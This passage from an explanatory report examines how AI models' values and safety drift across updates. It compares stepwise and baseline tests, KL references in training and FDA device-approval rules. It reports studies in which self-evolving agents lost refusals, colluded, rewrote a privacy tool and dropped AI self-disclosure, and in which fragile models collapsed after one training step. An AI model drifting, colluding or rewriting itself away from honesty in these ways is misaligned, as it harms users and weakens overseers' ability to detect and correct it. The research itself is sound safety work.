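A stepwise test with a limit of 20% would have rejected at least one of those rounds, while a baseline test with a limit of 30% would have passed every version. So stepwise tests can be too strict as well as too permissive. Larger steps also don't guarantee a more distant endpoint. The memory table's squared steps on mathematics add up to more than the shared adapter's on code (0.48 against 0.39), but the memory table finished closer to the original.

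Part of the memory table's advantage comes from its design. All seven languages together changed only 0.21% of its rows, and a text that uses none of those rows produces exactly the same representations as before. This helps explain why the changes stayed small, but not why they reversed. Wu used one order of languages and one training run for each method, so the amount of cancelling might differ in another run. The three methods ranked in the same order in a separate experiment with a smaller model, Llama-3-8B.

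A model can also change a lot internally without behaving worse. The original model solved 71 of the 128 mathematics problems. The merged adapters raised this to 94 despite a 64% change in representations, while the shared adapter lowered it to 32. Most of these swings coincided with changes in the number of answers whose final result the marking software could read, so they may reflect format more than mathematical ability.

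### Checking what the model learned along the way

The original model is also the wrong reference version for some questions. The memory table was the safest method when judged by distance from the original, but its forgetting of the languages it had learned was about as bad as the shared adapter's. How much of a language a model forgot depended mainly on how far its representations of that language had moved since the round in which it learned it (a rank correlation of 0.85 across languages and methods). These representations had moved by an average of 39% with the memory table, 38% with the shared adapter and 30% with the merged adapters.

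The same goes for values that a developer adds on purpose. Suppose version 5 is the first version that waits for seriously ill users to ask before discussing their prognosis. A comparison with version 0 can't show whether version 12 still does this properly, because version 0 never did it. The developer needs to use version 5 as the reference for this tendency, but can keep version 0 as the reference for how often the assistant declines to mislead.

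Another approach avoids accumulating steps at all. *Retrievable Gradients* compares ordinary continued training with a method that stores the change each document would make to the model. For each question, the method applies only the relevant changes, then restores the original weights. With ordinary training, average scores on three question-answering tests rose from 30.7 to 31.9 as the number of documents grew from 2,500 to 7,500, then fell to 27.8 at 10,000, so two small gains did not predict the later loss. With the temporary changes, scores rose throughout, from 37.7 to 44.1.

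### Fixed and moving references in training

Developers also choose a reference version inside training itself. When they train a model to earn a reward, such as a high score from a model of users' preferences, they often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The training then tries to maximize

reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model).

The KL divergence measures how much the two models differ in the probabilities they give to the same answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The reference can be one fixed model for every round, or it can be the model that the latest round started from, as in Roe and colleagues' preference training without restarts.

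If each round of training finds the best possible model, that model gives every answer a probability proportional to

reference probability × exp(reward/β).

Suppose the reward slightly favors misleading answers, enough that one round of training multiplies the odds of a misleading answer by 1.5. The original assistant misleads in 4% of cases. With a fixed reference, the odds increase only in the first round, because every later round has the same best model. With a moving reference, each round multiplies the odds by 1.5 again.

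| Rounds | Declines to mislead, fixed reference | Declines to mislead, moving reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 96% |
| 1 | 94% | 94% |
| 5 | 94% | 76% |
| 10 | 94% | 29% |
| 20 | 94% | 1% |

Twenty rounds with a moving reference therefore have the same result as a single round with a penalty one-twentieth as strong. The example assumes that the reward never changes, so every step goes in the same direction. Real rewards vary more, but a reward model that scores flattery slightly too high may keep doing so for many rounds.

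A developer can also cap the divergence directly. Pinsker's inequality converts a cap on KL divergence into a limit on behavior:

total variation ≤ √(KL/2).

Total variation is the largest difference in the probability that two models give to any set of answers, such as all the misleading ones. If the divergence over the test cases is at most 0.005, total variation is at most √0.0025 = 0.05, so the rate at which the assistant declines to mislead can change by at most 5 percentage points. With a fixed reference, the rate can't fall below 91%, however many rounds there are. With a moving reference, each round may add another 0.05, so after 20 rounds the bound reaches 1, the maximum possible total variation, and no longer rules out a complete change.

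Pinsker's inequality gives a worst-case bound that is loose for rates close to 100%. From 96%, a divergence of 0.005 allows a fall of only about 2 points in the first round. The allowance grows as the rate approaches 50%, so an assistant that used all of it in every round would be at about 54% after 11 rounds. A penalty in training doesn't by itself guarantee that the divergence stays under the cap, because a large enough reward can outweigh it. The developer would have to measure the divergence on the test cases and reject any version that exceeded the cap.

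### Why developers move the reference

Developers have good reasons to use a moving reference. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, explains that the model may diverge far from its initial reference over thousands of training steps, so the team periodically replaced the reference with the latest model to balance exploration against stability. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that if the reference stays fixed, the penalty can come to dominate training until the model hardly changes. Its remedy is to reset the reference periodically to a recent version.

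Weakening the penalty without resetting the reference doesn't seem to work as well. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resets with a fixed reference whose penalty weakens on a schedule. In theory, the schedule should lead to the same best model in each round, but resets performed better. The suggested explanation is that a recent reference keeps the model near answers that the reward model can still score accurately.

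The drawback of resets is that they change what the divergence measures. A reading of 0.005 might mean that the model has barely changed since the beginning, or only that it has barely changed since the last reset. Some developers use no reference. According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), successful reasoning systems such as DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero leave out the penalty.

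The reason for moving the reference is mostly to let the model gain ability. A developer who wants better mathematical reasoning wants the model to change a lot from the original, but presumably doesn't want its honesty to change too. One compromise is to use two penalties, one tied to a moving reference and the other to the original model. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) does this for image-generating models. It also adjusts the second penalty during training, since a strong one slows learning.

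Training and testing can also use different references. A developer can reset the training reference every few hundred steps and still compare each finished version with version 0 before release.

### How training after the first stage changes values

A fixed reference may help to preserve values as well as representations. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on mathematics or programming and tested 15 aspects of their behavior, including truthfulness, sycophancy and willingness to accept correction. In one comparison, they trained two of the models to imitate correct solutions, with and without a penalty for diverging from the original model. Scores moved by 4.68 percentage points on average without the penalty and by 2.29 with the strongest penalty. The penalty reduced improvements as well as declines, which is a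 drawback because about half of the changes that ordinary imitation caused across all four models were improvements.

Their results also bear on how much can be inferred about behavior from Wu's measurements. Changes in the models' internal representations of concepts such as refusal and sycophancy correlated strongly (up to 0.95) with changes in the corresponding behavior. But some behavior moved away from the original and then partly recovered while the internal distance kept growing, so a model that behaves as it used to may not have returned to its earlier internal state.

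The stage of training also matters. Bhatia and colleagues tracked models' stances on topics such as immigration and found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, largely sets those stances and does so early. When a small Llama model trained on conversations with GPT-3.5, its probability of a neutral answer on immigration approached its peak within the first 9% of this stage. The direction of the change depends on the examples. About 72% of the relevant conversations were neutral. In another dataset, Alpaca, 67% of the relevant examples supported the topic in question, and models trained on it became more supportive.

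Later training on people's preferences usually changed these stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which understates them for some topics. On climate change, one method raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.27 and another by 0.20. A plausible reason for the generally small changes is that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets differ mostly in style and seldom in stance.

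To test this explanation, the researchers made pairs of answers that took opposite sides. When the supportive answers were the preferred ones, a method called DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53. PPO, which penalizes distance from the fine-tuned model, changed it by no more than 0.02 in either direction, and weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts. But SimPO raised support by only 0.15, even though it has no reference model and DPO does. The reference model is therefore only one factor in how far values move.

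These experiments had a single stage of preference training. If a developer repeats that stage for each release, starting from the previous release, the reference version changes each time. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes post-training as a long series of stages and revisions, each of which may weaken what earlier ones established. It concludes that developers should measure forgetting over the whole series. This approach makes equal sense for values, and it requires a reference version from before the series began.

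### Alike before an update, different after it

Even a model that matches version 0 on every test may respond differently to the next update. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) built fragile models to look the same as ordinary ones in *black-box* tests, which examine only a model's inputs and outputs. They then gave both kinds the same update, a single training step on 32 harmless examples.

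| Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: safe responses to harmful requests | 98% | 97% |
| Fragile: safe responses to harmful requests | 95% | 9% |
| Ordinary: correct answers to trivia questions | 59% | 58% |
| Fragile: correct answers to trivia questions | 55% | 6% |

The researchers also prove that no black-box test, however extensive, can guarantee that a model will stay safe after an update. They don't claim that ordinary training produces models this fragile, and the ordinary models in their experiment were stable. The proof doesn't show how often such failures happen.

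"Small" has to describe the change in behavior, not the amount of training. One step on 32 examples is about as small as an update can be, yet it lowered the fragile model's safety score by 86 points. Either a stepwise or a baseline test would catch a fall like that, but only if the developer ran it after the update. A developer therefore can't skip the tests because the last version passed and the new training data look harmless.

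A developer could also test a copy of the model after a trial update, but the result may depend on the examples used. When the harmless examples were school mathematics problems, the fragile Llama model still responded safely to 92% of the harmful requests, so a trial with those problems alone would have missed the fault.

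## Models that rewrite their own instructions

A model can also update itself if its developer lets it edit its *system prompt*, the standing instructions it reads before every conversation. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models do this and decide when to stop. The weights never changed, so anyone can compare successive versions of a model by comparing their prompts.

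Every run began with an empty system prompt. The model wrote a draft, held test conversations with a copy of itself that used the draft, and judged the results. It could then adopt the draft, leave a note for its successor and begin again, or declare that further changes would not help. Each version therefore approved the next, just as each successive Gandhi agreed to take the next pill.

Stroganov ran each model three times in each of three modes, for a total of 54 runs. In "freedom" mode, the model had no set goal. In "happiness" mode, it was asked to make itself happier. In "improvement" mode, it was asked for a better version but could decide what "better" meant. Runs were normally limited to 20 revisions, though one GPT-4o run continued to 101.

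The measures differ in what they compare:

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Word overlap | Each prompt with the one before |
| Blind comparison of answers | Answers under one prompt with answers under the one before |
| Stated values | The first and final prompts of each run |
| Closeness to the base model | The final prompt with the model's account of its values when it has no prompt |

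### Different words, same values

Word overlap is the number of distinct words that two prompts share, divided by the number that appear in either. If two prompts have 100 distinct words each and share 70, their overlap is 70/130, or 0.54. GPT-4o's median overlap was between 0.43 and 0.55, depending on the mode, and in improvement mode about 30% of the words in each prompt were new. Yet the 50th version, which GPT-4o described in a note as a "remarkable evolution", kept the eight-section outline of the 49th and mainly swapped adjectives, such as "Unbounded" for "Enhanced".

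As with rates, the distance between the first and latest prompts (one minus their overlap) is at most the sum of the distances between neighboring prompts. At 0.46 per revision, that sum exceeds 1 after three revisions, so under this bound the first and latest prompts could have no words in common.

Grok-4 did almost the reverse, and in improvement mode its overlap rose above 0.9 within five revisions. Some later revisions only added a phrase such as "health literacy" or "user well-being" to a list of things to promote. In one run, a 78-word sentence grew into a 212-word list. A stepwise test of vocabulary would reject most of GPT-4o's revisions, even though they largely swapped synonyms, and pass most of Grok-4's later ones, which added new commitments.

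Stroganov reports that clarity, curiosity and honesty persisted in all six models, even through 101 revisions. The rule for shared values is lenient, since a value counts if it appears in at least five of each model's nine runs. For GPT-4o, which rarely writes "honest", words such as "accurate" and "transparent" count as honesty.

A keyword search of every version shows less stability. In 22 of the 54 runs, at least one of four core groups of words (for honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) was present in one prompt and missing from the next. GPT-4o and Gemini-3 Pro kept adding and dropping such words, while the two Claude models mostly dropped them as they shortened their prompts. In one happiness run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The words for helpfulness and uncertainty were gone. Their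 absence is weak evidence that the model's values changed, because it was presumably helpful before it had a prompt.

Value words can also miss a change that users would care about. In happiness mode, an early GPT-4o prompt contained the words "As an AI, I don't experience emotions in the human sense". By the tenth revision, the prompt no longer mentioned being an AI, and the final prompt began "In the boundless dance of existence, I find deep joy". Another of GPT-4o's three happiness runs kept a trace of the idea, ending with "a joyful and adaptive digital being". Nobody asked these versions if they were human. Whether GPT-4o still had the same values depends on whether the profile includes being open about what it is.

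### Closer to its own base than to a stranger's

Stroganov tested where the values came from by asking each model three neutral questions about its values, with no system prompt, and searching the answers for 14 groups of value words. For all five models still available, the final prompts were closer on average to the model's own answers than to the other models' answers. The margin ranged from 0.03 for Grok-4 to 0.17 for GPT-4o, on a scale where 1 is complete overlap. Final prompts from the same model were also more similar to each other than prompts from different models were (0.59 against 0.48), which suggests weak attractors like those in the telephone chains.

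Stroganov concludes that the values were already in the base models and did not come from the loop. The direction of the result supports this, but the measure is coarse. Most models' answers used 11 to 13 of the 14 groups, leaving little room for the models to differ. The comparison is also better at detecting which model a system came from than whether its values have stayed the same, because a model could drift a long way and still be closer to its own starting point than to another company's model.

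### Twenty comparisons between neighbors

The blind comparison is the only measure of what the models did. For a sample of revisions in improvement mode, Stroganov took a question the model had used in its own tests and generated one answer under the old prompt and one under the new. The model, running on the old prompt, then chose the better answer without knowing which was which. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times.

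| Model | Runs that ended by the model's own choice | New answer better | Old answer better | No consistent preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o had no consistent preference in any of its 20 comparisons, which ran from the first revision to the 96th. Each comparison was between neighboring versions, and versions 1 and 101 never answered the same question, so the results don't show that its conduct stayed the same for 101 revisions. Even for neighbors, 20 ties out of 20 are compatible with a real difference in up to about 14% of revisions, at the 95% confidence level.

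A tie also doesn't mean that the answers were alike. A judge that always picked the first answer it saw would produce 20 ties however different the answers were. GPT-4o was also judging itself. The test was poorly suited to measuring values, since 78% of the questions GPT-4o wrote in this mode were routine requests for help and only 4% raised an ethical difficulty. An assistant could become much more willing to mislead users without this test detecting it.

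Stopping revision was the clearest protection against drift in these runs. The Claude models usually stopped within three revisions and rejected about 70% of their own drafts, while GPT-4o rejected 3.6%. Stroganov discloses that Claude helped write the paper, but the logs are public. None of the models accounted for the possibility that a difference between two test conversations was due to chance.

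### Agents that learn on the job

Restoring an earlier prompt may not restore earlier behavior if the agent also has a memory. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, replaced an agent's cautious self-description with a decisive one, let the agent build up memories, and then put the original description back. A judge scored the agent's decisiveness at 2.0 with the original description, 7.0 with the new one and the memories, and 5.4 after the restoration, so about two-thirds of the change remained (3.4 of 5.0 points). The experiment used five tasks and one family of models. Tallam cautions that a later pilot could not distinguish a lasting effect from the disturbance that any added text might cause.

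*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes measuring an agent's stated commitments separately from its decisions. It counts a difference between two models as drift only if that difference is larger than the variation between two runs of the same agent.

Agents that learn from real tasks have shown much larger changes in behavior than Stroganov's comparisons could detect. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents before and after the agents changed their own weights, memory, tools or workflow. One programming agent spent three rounds solving ordinary software problems and writing down strategies based on what it had learned. It had refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code, but with the strategies in its context it refused only 54.4%. The attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, so more than half of the drop in refusals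 did not lead to successful attacks. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

The speed of the change depended on which part of the system was changing. When models trained themselves on tasks they had generated, safety fell gradually over 200 steps. A customer-service agent with a growing memory seemed stable until round 60, shortly after it received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund. As with the edited documents, a stepwise test would be more likely to catch the sudden collapse than the gradual decline. The exact timing of the collapse is uncertain because Shao and colleagues tested the agent on only ten queries every ten rounds.

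A before-and-after test can't show by itself that learning caused a particular failure, because an agent's behavior also varies by chance. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave the same tasks to a paired agent that could not modify itself. The self-modifying agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and the paired agents failed none. However, a search had selected tests that the paired agents passed, which largely explains the zero. Across all the candidate tests from that search, the self-modifying agents failed 32% and the paired agents 24%. The difference is still clear but much smaller, and those tests were also designed to provoke failures.

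Many failures began with a useful rule that an agent applied too broadly. An agent might learn to combine details from different records for one task and then do so for everyone. In one case, an agent rewrote a tool so that it hid private information only on request. A reviewer comparing that tool with its previous version might have approved the change as a convenience.

### Does safety have to decline?

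Several papers treat decline as close to inevitable. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that a 1% loss per generation, small enough to pass each check, adds up to about 40% after 50 generations. This calculation (0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.6) assumes that the losses never slow or reverse. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), refusal rates in three model families fell from 96–99% to around 70–75% over 500 steps. Most of the fall came in the first 200 steps, and the rates then began to level off. The average loss was about 0.05 percentage points per step, too little for any stepwise test to detect.

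Agents in a group can also influence one another. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, had eight agents play a three-round game that rewarded collusion only if enough of them joined in. Each agent saw what the others had done. When two or four colluders were enough, collusion spread, even among agents trained against it. When it took six or eight, early failures made the agents less likely to try again. So whether bad conduct spreads depends on whether it is rewarded, which a developer can sometimes control.

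Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, make the strongest claim, that a society of agents cannot keep evolving, be completely isolated and stay safe. They represent safety as an ideal distribution of outputs. In an isolated society, each state depends only on the one before, so information about the ideal can be lost but not regained:

information in the next state ≤ information in the present state.

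This doesn't prove that information must be lost, because the two sides can be equal. Wang and colleagues add that each round trains on a limited sample of texts, which can miss rare kinds of safe output, as in model collapse. Assuming that these missed outputs become less likely in the next round, they show that isolated societies "typically" move away from the ideal, which is weaker than showing that they must. Their measure also rises if every output stays safe but the outputs become less varied, so part of the predicted loss of safety could be only a loss of variety.

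Their evidence is also limited. They describe posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents elaborated a mock religion called Crustafarianism and went along with a plan to destroy human civilization. These are selected cases with no earlier measurement for comparison. In an experiment, agents based on Qwen3-8B trained one another for 20 rounds, and the harmfulness of their answers under attack rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. No comparable group received outside feedback, so the experiment can't show that isolation caused the increase. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) leaves open whether a closed loop can preserve safety.

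One remedy Wang and colleagues suggest is to periodically compare the agents with their original base model and partly reset them if they have moved too far. This could work even without contact with people. If the society keeps a copy of its first version, that copy is part of every later state, so the society never loses the information the copy holds about the ideal. The agents might still fail to act on that information, but the inequality would no longer give a reason to expect a decline.

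## Approving updates to medical software: compare with the last version or the first?

Drug regulators have long had to decide how much worse a new product may be than an old one. A *non-inferiority trial* tests whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than an existing one. The new treatment usually has some other advantage, such as a lower price. The researchers set a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss they will accept, and then look for strong evidence that the real loss is smaller. With the usual 5% error rate, a drug that is worse by exactly the margin has at most a 1 in 20 chance of passing.

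Suppose an existing drug cures 80% of patients and the margin is 5 percentage points. A new drug that cures 76% can pass if the trial is large enough. If the next trial uses that drug as its reference, one that cures 72% can pass, and after five such rounds the cure rate is 60%. Statisticians call this gradual loss *bio-creep*. It can happen even if every trial's conclusion is correct, because each new drug is compared only with the one before it.

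### Two rules and a stricter one

Software is much easier to change than a drug, so the risk is greater. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved only "locked" medical algorithms, which did not change after approval, but it was considering letting manufacturers release updates under procedures agreed in advance. Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated the effects of different procedures in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019).

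One of the devices they discuss, ContaCT, flags brain scans that may show a blocked artery and alerts a specialist. It has a *sensitivity* of 87%, the share of scans with a blockage that it flags, and a *specificity* of 89%, the share of scans without one that it leaves alone. An update could raise one and lower the other. Feng and colleagues therefore count a new version as acceptable relative to a reference version if, for a margin ε,

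new score ≥ reference score − ε on every measure, and new score > reference score on at least one.

This relation is transitive only when the margin is zero. In that case, if each update loses nothing and gains something, the same is true of the updates combined.

The rules they compare use the same test with different references:

- *Reset* compares each candidate with the latest approved version, so it is a stepwise test.
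- *Baseline* compares each candidate with the first approved version.
- Two stricter rules compare each candidate with every version approved so far.

To provoke bio-creep, they simulated a manufacturer whose updates each lose half the margin on one measure and gain a quarter of it on the other, with the two measures swapping roles each time. With a margin of 0.05, that is a loss of 0.025 and a gain of 0.0125. From a starting point of 0.80 on both measures, the arithmetic goes like this:

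| Approved updates | Sensitivity | Specificity | Acceptable relative to the last version | Acceptable relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7750 | 0.8125 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.7875 | 0.7875 | yes | no |
| 3 | 0.7625 | 0.8000 | yes | no |
| 4 | 0.7750 | 0.7750 | yes | no |
| 20 | 0.6750 | 0.6750 | yes | no |

Each pair of updates lowers both measures by 0.0125, so 20 updates lower each by 0.125, two and a half times the margin. The second update is well within the margin on both measures, but it already fails the comparison with the first version because it is no better on either measure.

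### How the rules performed

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times. They call an approval bad if the new version is unacceptable relative to any version approved earlier. The table gives the highest average number of bad approvals in any window of 15 time points. In the second scenario, the proposed versions improve for the first 15 time points, then alternate between getting worse for ten time points and getting better for ten.

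| Rule | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Steady decline: bad approvals | Rise, then falls and rises: final sensitivity | Rise, then falls and rises: bad approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.788 | 0 | 0.697 | 0 |
| Reset | 0.715 | 1.18 | 0.801 | 0.02 |
| Baseline | 0.779 | 0.06 | 0.749 | 6.30 |
| All versions, fixed error budget | 0.778 | 0 | 0.799 | 0 |
| All versions, budget that can grow | 0.777 | 0 | 0.799 | 0 |

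Reset crept in the first scenario, as the arithmetic predicts. It approved about nine updates, while the other rules approved about one each.

In the second scenario, Baseline did worst of the rules that test updates. (Approving every update without a test produced 15 bad approvals.) The first version had a poor sensitivity, about 0.70, so Baseline would still accept a version at 0.71 after the software had improved to about 0.80. Baseline protects patients from software worse than the original but lets a manufacturer lose every gain made since.

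Reset did very well in the second scenario because both measures fall together, and it rejects a new version that is better at nothing. It fails when each loss comes with a gain somewhere else. Most updates to an AI assistant are like this, because a developer seldom releases a version that improves nothing. If the assistant became 2 points less honest with every update but also a little better at programming, Reset would approve all 20 updates.

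### Comparing with every approved version

The stricter rules set a minimum score on each measure that can rise but never fall. Leaving measurement error aside, a new version can't score more than the margin below the best score any approved version has reached on that measure. For a developer who wants to keep values from shifting in either direction, the equivalent is to keep each new version within 10 points of every earlier one, so that the whole lineage spans at most 10 points.

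Feng and colleagues limit the extra data that so many comparisons could require by testing a candidate against the oldest version first and stopping at the first failure. A bad candidate can be approved only if it wrongly passes the first comparison it should fail. The chance of that is at most the error rate of a single test, however many comparisons follow.

A separate problem is that a manufacturer that submits enough bad updates will eventually get one approved by luck. The stricter rules therefore set an *error budget* of at most 0.2 bad approvals, on average, in any window of 15 time points. Spread evenly over 15 proposals, that is an error rate of about 1.3% each, compared with 5% for each test under Reset or Baseline. Each proposal uses part of the budget, which becomes available again when the proposal leaves the window.

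One of the two rules also enlarges the budget whenever a version proves better than the last "benchmark", with no allowance for being slightly worse. If ordinary approvals enlarged the budget instead, a manufacturer could cheat by alternating forever between a version that scores 0.80 and 0.82 on the two measures and one that scores 0.82 and 0.80. Each is acceptable relative to the other, so every switch would enlarge the budget even though nothing had improved.

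The stricter rules are slower to approve good updates. In a simulation where every proposal was a large improvement, all the rules that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 0.80, but average sensitivity over the whole period was 0.771 under Reset and between 0.753 and 0.757 under the stricter rules. A delay like that means some missed strokes if the device detects strokes, but a slower release seems a minor drawback if it helps keep an assistant honest.

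The budget also renews with each window, so over ten windows it permits an average of up to two bad approvals. An infinite window would prevent this, but the budget would run out and approvals would nearly stop. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts might do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic rule in between.

### When the patients change

These simulations mostly assume that the patient population stays the same. In one that doesn't, the versions alternate in which performs better, as might happen if different kinds of patients came in different seasons. There, one of the stricter rules approved updates that looked good at the time but were worse on average, and its average sensitivity was lower than if no updates had been made (0.687 against 0.712).

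Refusing all updates doesn't solve the problem either. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, trained a model to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, then left it unchanged. Over ten years of records, its average prediction error rose from 0.08 to 0.10. For another model, trained on restaurant and shop reviews from January 2008 to predict their star ratings, the average error rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars in about a decade.

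An old reference version is hard to use once the patients have changed. If the manufacturer compares the new version's score on today's patients with the old version's original score, the result mixes changes in the software with changes in the patients. Running the old version on today's patients makes the comparison fair but lowers the standard, because the old version now performs worse than it did originally.

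Feng compares the software with a fixed penalty for making no prediction, rather than with an earlier version. If the penalty is 0.1, software whose average error is well above 0.1 is worse than making no prediction, however earlier versions performed. The method runs several approval strategies at once, gives more weight to those that have recently done well, and can always decline to predict. Feng proves that the average loss stays below the penalty plus a margin, provided that the population does not change too fast and the correct answers become available for a sample of patients at each step. On the hospital records, the method kept the average loss at about 0.08.

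A developer's test cases can also go out of date. Suppose users start asking the assistant about new products, and version 0 declines to mislead in only 88% of these cases. If later versions may score up to 10 points below version 0, a score of 78% would now be allowed. Comparing against version 0 still shows how much the assistant has changed, but the developer also needs a fixed minimum, such as 90% of current cases.

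### An error budget for agents that change themselves

A stepwise test can guarantee progress if every update must bring a real gain. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools while the underlying language model stays fixed. Each adopted version becomes the reference for the next. A candidate is adopted only if it improves enough on tasks the current version fails and its performance changes little on tasks the current version does well. If the current version fails 20% of the time and the allowed average change on the other 80% is 0.05, changes on those other tasks could lower the overall score by up to 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so improvement on the failed tasks must raise it by more than 0.04.

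Any single verdict could be wrong, so Cai and colleagues limit the total chance of error and divide it among the updates. If the chances of error add up to at most 5%, the total gain is at least the sum of the gains guaranteed at each step, with a probability of at least 95%. Over 20 updates, each could have an error rate of 0.25%. With no planned last update, the rates would have to keep shrinking, as limits on drift would. If users' tasks change over time, the guaranteed total gain shrinks by the accumulated amount of that change.

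This avoids bio-creep because "better than" is transitive, but it guarantees improvement only in the overall score. Cai and colleagues also bound how far performance on individual tasks can move from the first version, counting gains and losses alike. Suppose the agent starts with a score of 0.8, fails about 20% of the time, and must gain at least 0.05 from failed tasks at each update. Without measurement error, their bound on the average change per task is

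0.2 + 0.23 × number of updates.

After four updates this bound exceeds 1, the largest change possible, so it no longer rules anything out. An agent could therefore improve at every step and still end up behaving very differently. If its score didn't count misleading answers, the guarantee would not cover honesty.

### Medical devices cleared by comparison

The US system for medical devices has relied on comparisons with earlier products since 1976. Under the 510(k) route, the FDA clears a device if it is "substantially equivalent" to a *predicate*, a device already legally on the market. O'Reilly (2019), in *Left to Our Own Devices, What Did We Get Wrong?*, recalls helping to negotiate the 1976 law. The drafters wanted to avoid the cost and complexity of the approval process for new drugs, and they intended substantial equivalence as a temporary bridge between older and newer devices.

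The 510(k) pathway has become the main route for medical AI. Kim's *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (2026) reports that the FDA has authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, 96% of them through 510(k). Yearly approvals rose from 18 in 2016 to 235 in 2024. Kim argues that equivalence doesn't suit machine learning and that medical AI should be regulated as a drug or by a new center within the FDA.

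A cleared device can serve as the predicate for another, which allows long chains. Substantial equivalence permits some differences, so the last device in a chain may differ a great deal from the first. The ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, was cleared through 510(k), and its manufacturer recalled it in 2010 after many of the implants had failed. The recall alone doesn't show that a chain of small differences caused the failures.

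A chain can also link different kinds of technology. Kim questions why the FDA treats AI-enabled devices as substantially equivalent to pre-AI technologies.

The system's defenders can point out that equivalence is a minimum and that many new devices are better than their predicates. A predicate's age is also a poor guide to its quality. In 2019, the FDA proposed publishing a list of devices cleared on the basis of older predicates, to push manufacturers towards modern ones. *CDRH's New Draft Guidances to Continue to Modernize the 510(k) Program* (2023) explains that the agency dropped its focus on age after public comments, partly because some implants have a long history of safe use.

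The disagreement resembles the choice between Reset and Baseline. Using a recent predicate raises the standard as technology improves, but it allows small losses to build up. Using an old one prevents that but may hold new devices to an outdated standard. The FDA's 2023 draft guidance recommends choosing a predicate by its record rather than its age: it should continue to perform safely, have no unresolved safety problems and not have been recalled for a design fault. A manufacturer that can find only a recalled predicate may still use it if it explains the choice and tests for the known problem.

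### Changes to a device already on the market

The FDA is stricter about a manufacturer's changes to its own device. Small changes need no new 510(k), but the manufacturer must compare each changed device with the one the FDA most recently cleared, not with the previous changed version. This rule appeared in older FDA guidance and remained in the 2017 guidance. National Law Review's *Letter to File or New 510(k)?* adds that manufacturers must assess the cumulative effect of changes made together.

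This is a baseline test whose reference version changes only after an outside review. If the assistant's developer had to seek clearance whenever the rate fell more than 3 points below the last cleared version, the first 2-point fall would need no review. The second would, because the rate would then be 4 points below that version. The rate could still fall to 56%, but regulators would have examined the assistant about ten times by then.

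Since December 2022, US law has also let manufacturers get a series of changes approved in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The device must be safe and effective without the changes. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends including a description of the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. The August 2025 edition keeps these three parts.

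Under the 2024 text, manufacturers should compare each modified device with both the original and the last modified version. They must also describe the cumulative impact of all planned changes. In one example, a manufacturer plans to retrain software that monitors intensive-care patients so that it raises fewer false alarms, provided its sensitivity stays within a fixed margin of the original device's. If a change fails its test and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, it must not release the change. The guidance is not binding, but manufacturers that depart from an approved plan may need to make a new submission.

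A version changed under a plan also can't become the reference for later comparisons until the FDA has reviewed it. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, only the version that the FDA cleared or approved before the changes can serve as a predicate. The changed version becomes eligible once the FDA clears it in a later submission.

Comparing each update with both the first and last versions catches more than either comparison does, but it can still miss a slow loss of earlier gains. Suppose an assistant's score starts at 76%, rises to 96%, and then drops 2 points with each update. If the limits are 3 points below the last version and 10 below the first, the score could fall to 66% without failing either test. A limit of 10 points below the best approved version would reject the sixth of these updates, which lowers the score to 84%.

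## Releasing a new version of a frontier model: EU rules and developers' reports

The European Union also asks less of a developer when a new AI model resembles one that already passed a review, but it limits which models can serve as the reference. The rule is in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. The chapter covers models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm.

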